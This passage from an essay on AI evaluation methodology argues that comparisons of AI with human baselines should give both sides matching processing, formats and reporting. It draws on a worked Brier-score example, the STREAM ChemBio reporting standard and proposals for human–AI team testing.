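The second step can lead to the opposite mistake, which is scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation". Firestone adds that people often picture a skilled person on a good day and compare that ideal with a machine working in poor conditions. Well-paid, well-prepared experts are a sensible baseline only if the AI is also well prepared and the report calls them experts instead of "humans".

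### A worked example

In this invented example, ten people and ten runs of a model forecast the same 300 events. The raw score for each side is the average of its ten separate Brier scores. For the processed score, the researchers average each side's ten forecasts on every question, then apply Platt scaling fitted on last year's questions. Lower is better for both scores.

| | Raw | Processed | Processing gain |
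|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.180 | 0.150 | 0.030 |
| People | 0.185 | 0.160 | 0.025 |
| AI's lead | 0.005 | 0.010 | |

Comparing the AI's processed score with the people's raw score gives the AI a lead of 0.035. Processing both scores reduces the lead to 0.010, because processing raises the people's score by 0.025.

The lead also becomes less certain. If the standard error of the gap is 0.006 in both comparisons, the headline lead is nearly six standard errors from zero, but the matched lead is only 1.7. The 95% interval for the matched lead runs from −0.002 to 0.022, so the two sides could be equally good.

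The figure of 0.035 would still be right for somebody choosing between the complete AI service and a single analyst. Somebody choosing between the service and a panel of ten analysts, with the same recalibration, should use 0.010. One raw run of the model beats a typical person by 0.005, and the processed panel would beat that run by 0.020. Readers can find the number they need only if the study publishes all four scores.

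If the processing has several stages, the study should also give a score after each one, as Alur and colleagues did for the AIA Forecaster.

### What existing standards ask for

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) lists 46 criteria for a good benchmark, one of which is that it includes a human performance level. A benchmark can meet that criterion with a human score obtained under very different conditions from the AI's.

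The checklist by Wei and colleagues goes much further, with recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines. It is mainly a tool for getting a sound human score, but later researchers also cite their work on differences between the human and AI sides of a comparison. They cite it to point out that both scores need comparable statistics and measures of uncertainty, and that a test shortened to save people's time may no longer be comparable with the AI's version.

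*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological abilities. Its 28 criteria include how to report the conditions for both the AI and the people it is compared with. For the AI, developers should describe the prompts, tools and scaffold, and say whether they selected the best of several answers. For full credit, they must also report the limits on time or tokens. For people, developers should report how many took part, their qualifications, the time they had and the resources they could use. For full credit, they must also describe how they motivated the participants and disclose any important differences between the human and AI tests.

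STREAM assesses only the reporting, so it does not require the human and AI sides to match. A flawed comparison can get full marks if the developer describes it fully. In a footnote, STREAM calls for the same metrics and methods of analysis "wherever possible", which comes close to calling for equal processing. But no criterion calls for a human score with retries or pooling, and STREAM does not clearly require a single-attempt AI score beside a best-of-five score. It calls for results under alternative conditions, but notes that changing only the sampling method is usually not enough to meet that criterion.

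McCaslin and colleagues illustrate good reporting with fictional examples, which also show how unequal effort could affect a comparison. In these examples, a team of six works full-time for eight weeks to get the best performance from the model across its tests. The team generates five answers to each question, keeps the one that scores highest, and allows up to three more tries on questions that go badly. The 15 experts get good pay, internet access and eight hours for the whole test, but McCaslin and colleagues mention no second attempts for them. The model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with more scaffolding, a larger budget and the best of five answers. The experts average 62%. If these figures describe the same test, the model outscores the experts only with help that they did not get.

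This imbalance suits STREAM's purpose. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know what a determined user could get out of it, so generous elicitation makes sense, and the expert score is a rough threshold for danger. But the same 63.7% would be poor evidence that the model knows more than an expert.

Actual reports fall well short of the standard. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None fully described how the developers had elicited the model's abilities, and none specified what results would have changed their conclusions. The Gemini report gave no human expert scores. All three reports came out before STREAM, which McCaslin and Righetti helped write, so the findings are more useful for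 showing what reports need to improve than for judging the developers.

Reed and colleagues' own attempt to fill in the missing human scores shows why test format matters. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the experts had to identify every correct statement, while Gemini took an easier version with one correct choice per question. Reed and colleagues disclose this difference in a caption. The results for o3 suggest how large the effect can be. It scored 59% on the easier version and 44% on the harder one, where experts scored about 22%. Its lead over the experts is therefore about 22 points when the formats match and 37 when they differ, although the two versions also had slightly different questions.

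### Expert time is expensive

Human baselines can be expensive. In STREAM's fictional example, paying 15 experts $200 an hour for eight hours would cost $24,000 before bonuses, and asking each for several attempts would multiply that.

But pooling and recalibration usually need no extra expert time. If several people have already answered each question, researchers can compute a median or majority vote from those answers, as they could with the diagnoses in Microsoft's study. Researchers who can't afford to give people more help can instead give the AI less, for example by scoring a single attempt. That score is often already in the data, and it costs very little to produce if not.

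Researchers can also test people on a sample of the questions, as long as they compare human and AI performance on that same sample. Some comparisons will still be illegal, dangerous or too expensive. In those cases, STREAM asks developers to explain why they have no human baseline and to offer another reference point, such as score thresholds set by a panel of experts. These thresholds can inform a decision about risk, but they can't support a claim that an AI performs as well as people.

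### Some help has no human equivalent

Nobody can erase a person's memory between attempts, so a person's second try is never independent of the first. Nobody can run a thousand copies of one doctor, either. Models also can't use some of the methods people use. For example, a text-only model cannot examine a patient.

Firestone answers that researchers sometimes need different procedures to give humans and AI an equivalent opportunity. One study found that people suddenly lose the ability to recognise an object when a picture is cropped beyond a certain point, while a network's accuracy declines gradually. But the researchers had chosen the cropped pictures to suit human vision. When another team chose them to suit the network, its accuracy also dropped suddenly.

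The nearest human equivalent to repeated attempts is usually a group of similar people, though the match is imperfect because people vary more than runs of one model do. If the AI had help with no rough human equivalent, the study can report its score with and without that help and name the help in the claim. For example, "better than doctors when it can choose among 1,000 attempts" is less impressive than "better than doctors", but clearer.

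### Human baselines age

McCaslin and colleagues consider human performance a steadier reference point than the best recent AI score. If developers compare each new model only with the previous one, every improvement can look small even as capability reaches a dangerous level.

A human baseline can go out of date, as on ForecastBench, when people get better tools or the questions change. For a fixed test, a fairly inexpensive way to check the baseline is to have a few new people answer some of the original questions. If they score about the same as the first group, the old baseline is probably still usable. Forecasting questions can't be reused once the answers are known, so a forecasting benchmark needs people to forecast new questions.

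Deciding which tools to allow in a human baseline is harder now that many professionals' usual tools include AI. If AI is allowed, the baseline measures people working with AI rather than people working without it. Both measurements are useful, but a study that switches from one to the other between rounds should say so.

### Testing people and AI together

Some researchers would rather test the combination directly. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a web page about the project, they write the team's performance as

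$$Y=f(K,L)$$

where $K$ is the AI's budget in tokens or computing power and $L$ is minutes of human time. A study would report the score for people alone, $f(0,L)$, for the AI alone, $f(K,0)$, and for the team, $f(K,L)$. This puts both budgets in named units and shows what each side adds.

In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors using GPT-4 scored about 2 points higher than doctors without it and about 16 points lower than GPT-4 alone.

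Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, suggest starting with real software issues and four conditions: people alone, AI alone, people and AI working at the same time, and people and AI taking turns. Researchers would measure how many issues are solved, how often people accept wrong suggestions, and whether people get better or worse at working unaided. The proposal is partly a response to the concern that tests of AI against people may steer developers towards replacing workers. That concern is a reason to run team tests as well, but it doesn't make the results of other tests less accurate.

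A team score can't show whether an AI working alone matches a person. Two AI systems could produce equally good teams even if one could do the whole job alone and the other only catches its partner's mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues accept that tests of AI alone address a different question and should continue, for instance for self-driving cars.

Team tests share most of the fairness problems of uplift trials. Kulveit and colleagues call people's skill at using AI a particularly important confounder that researchers need to learn to measure. To save money, researchers could have language models play the human partners in early tests, but Kulveit and colleagues expect the models to show too little fatigue, bias and variety to replace real people.
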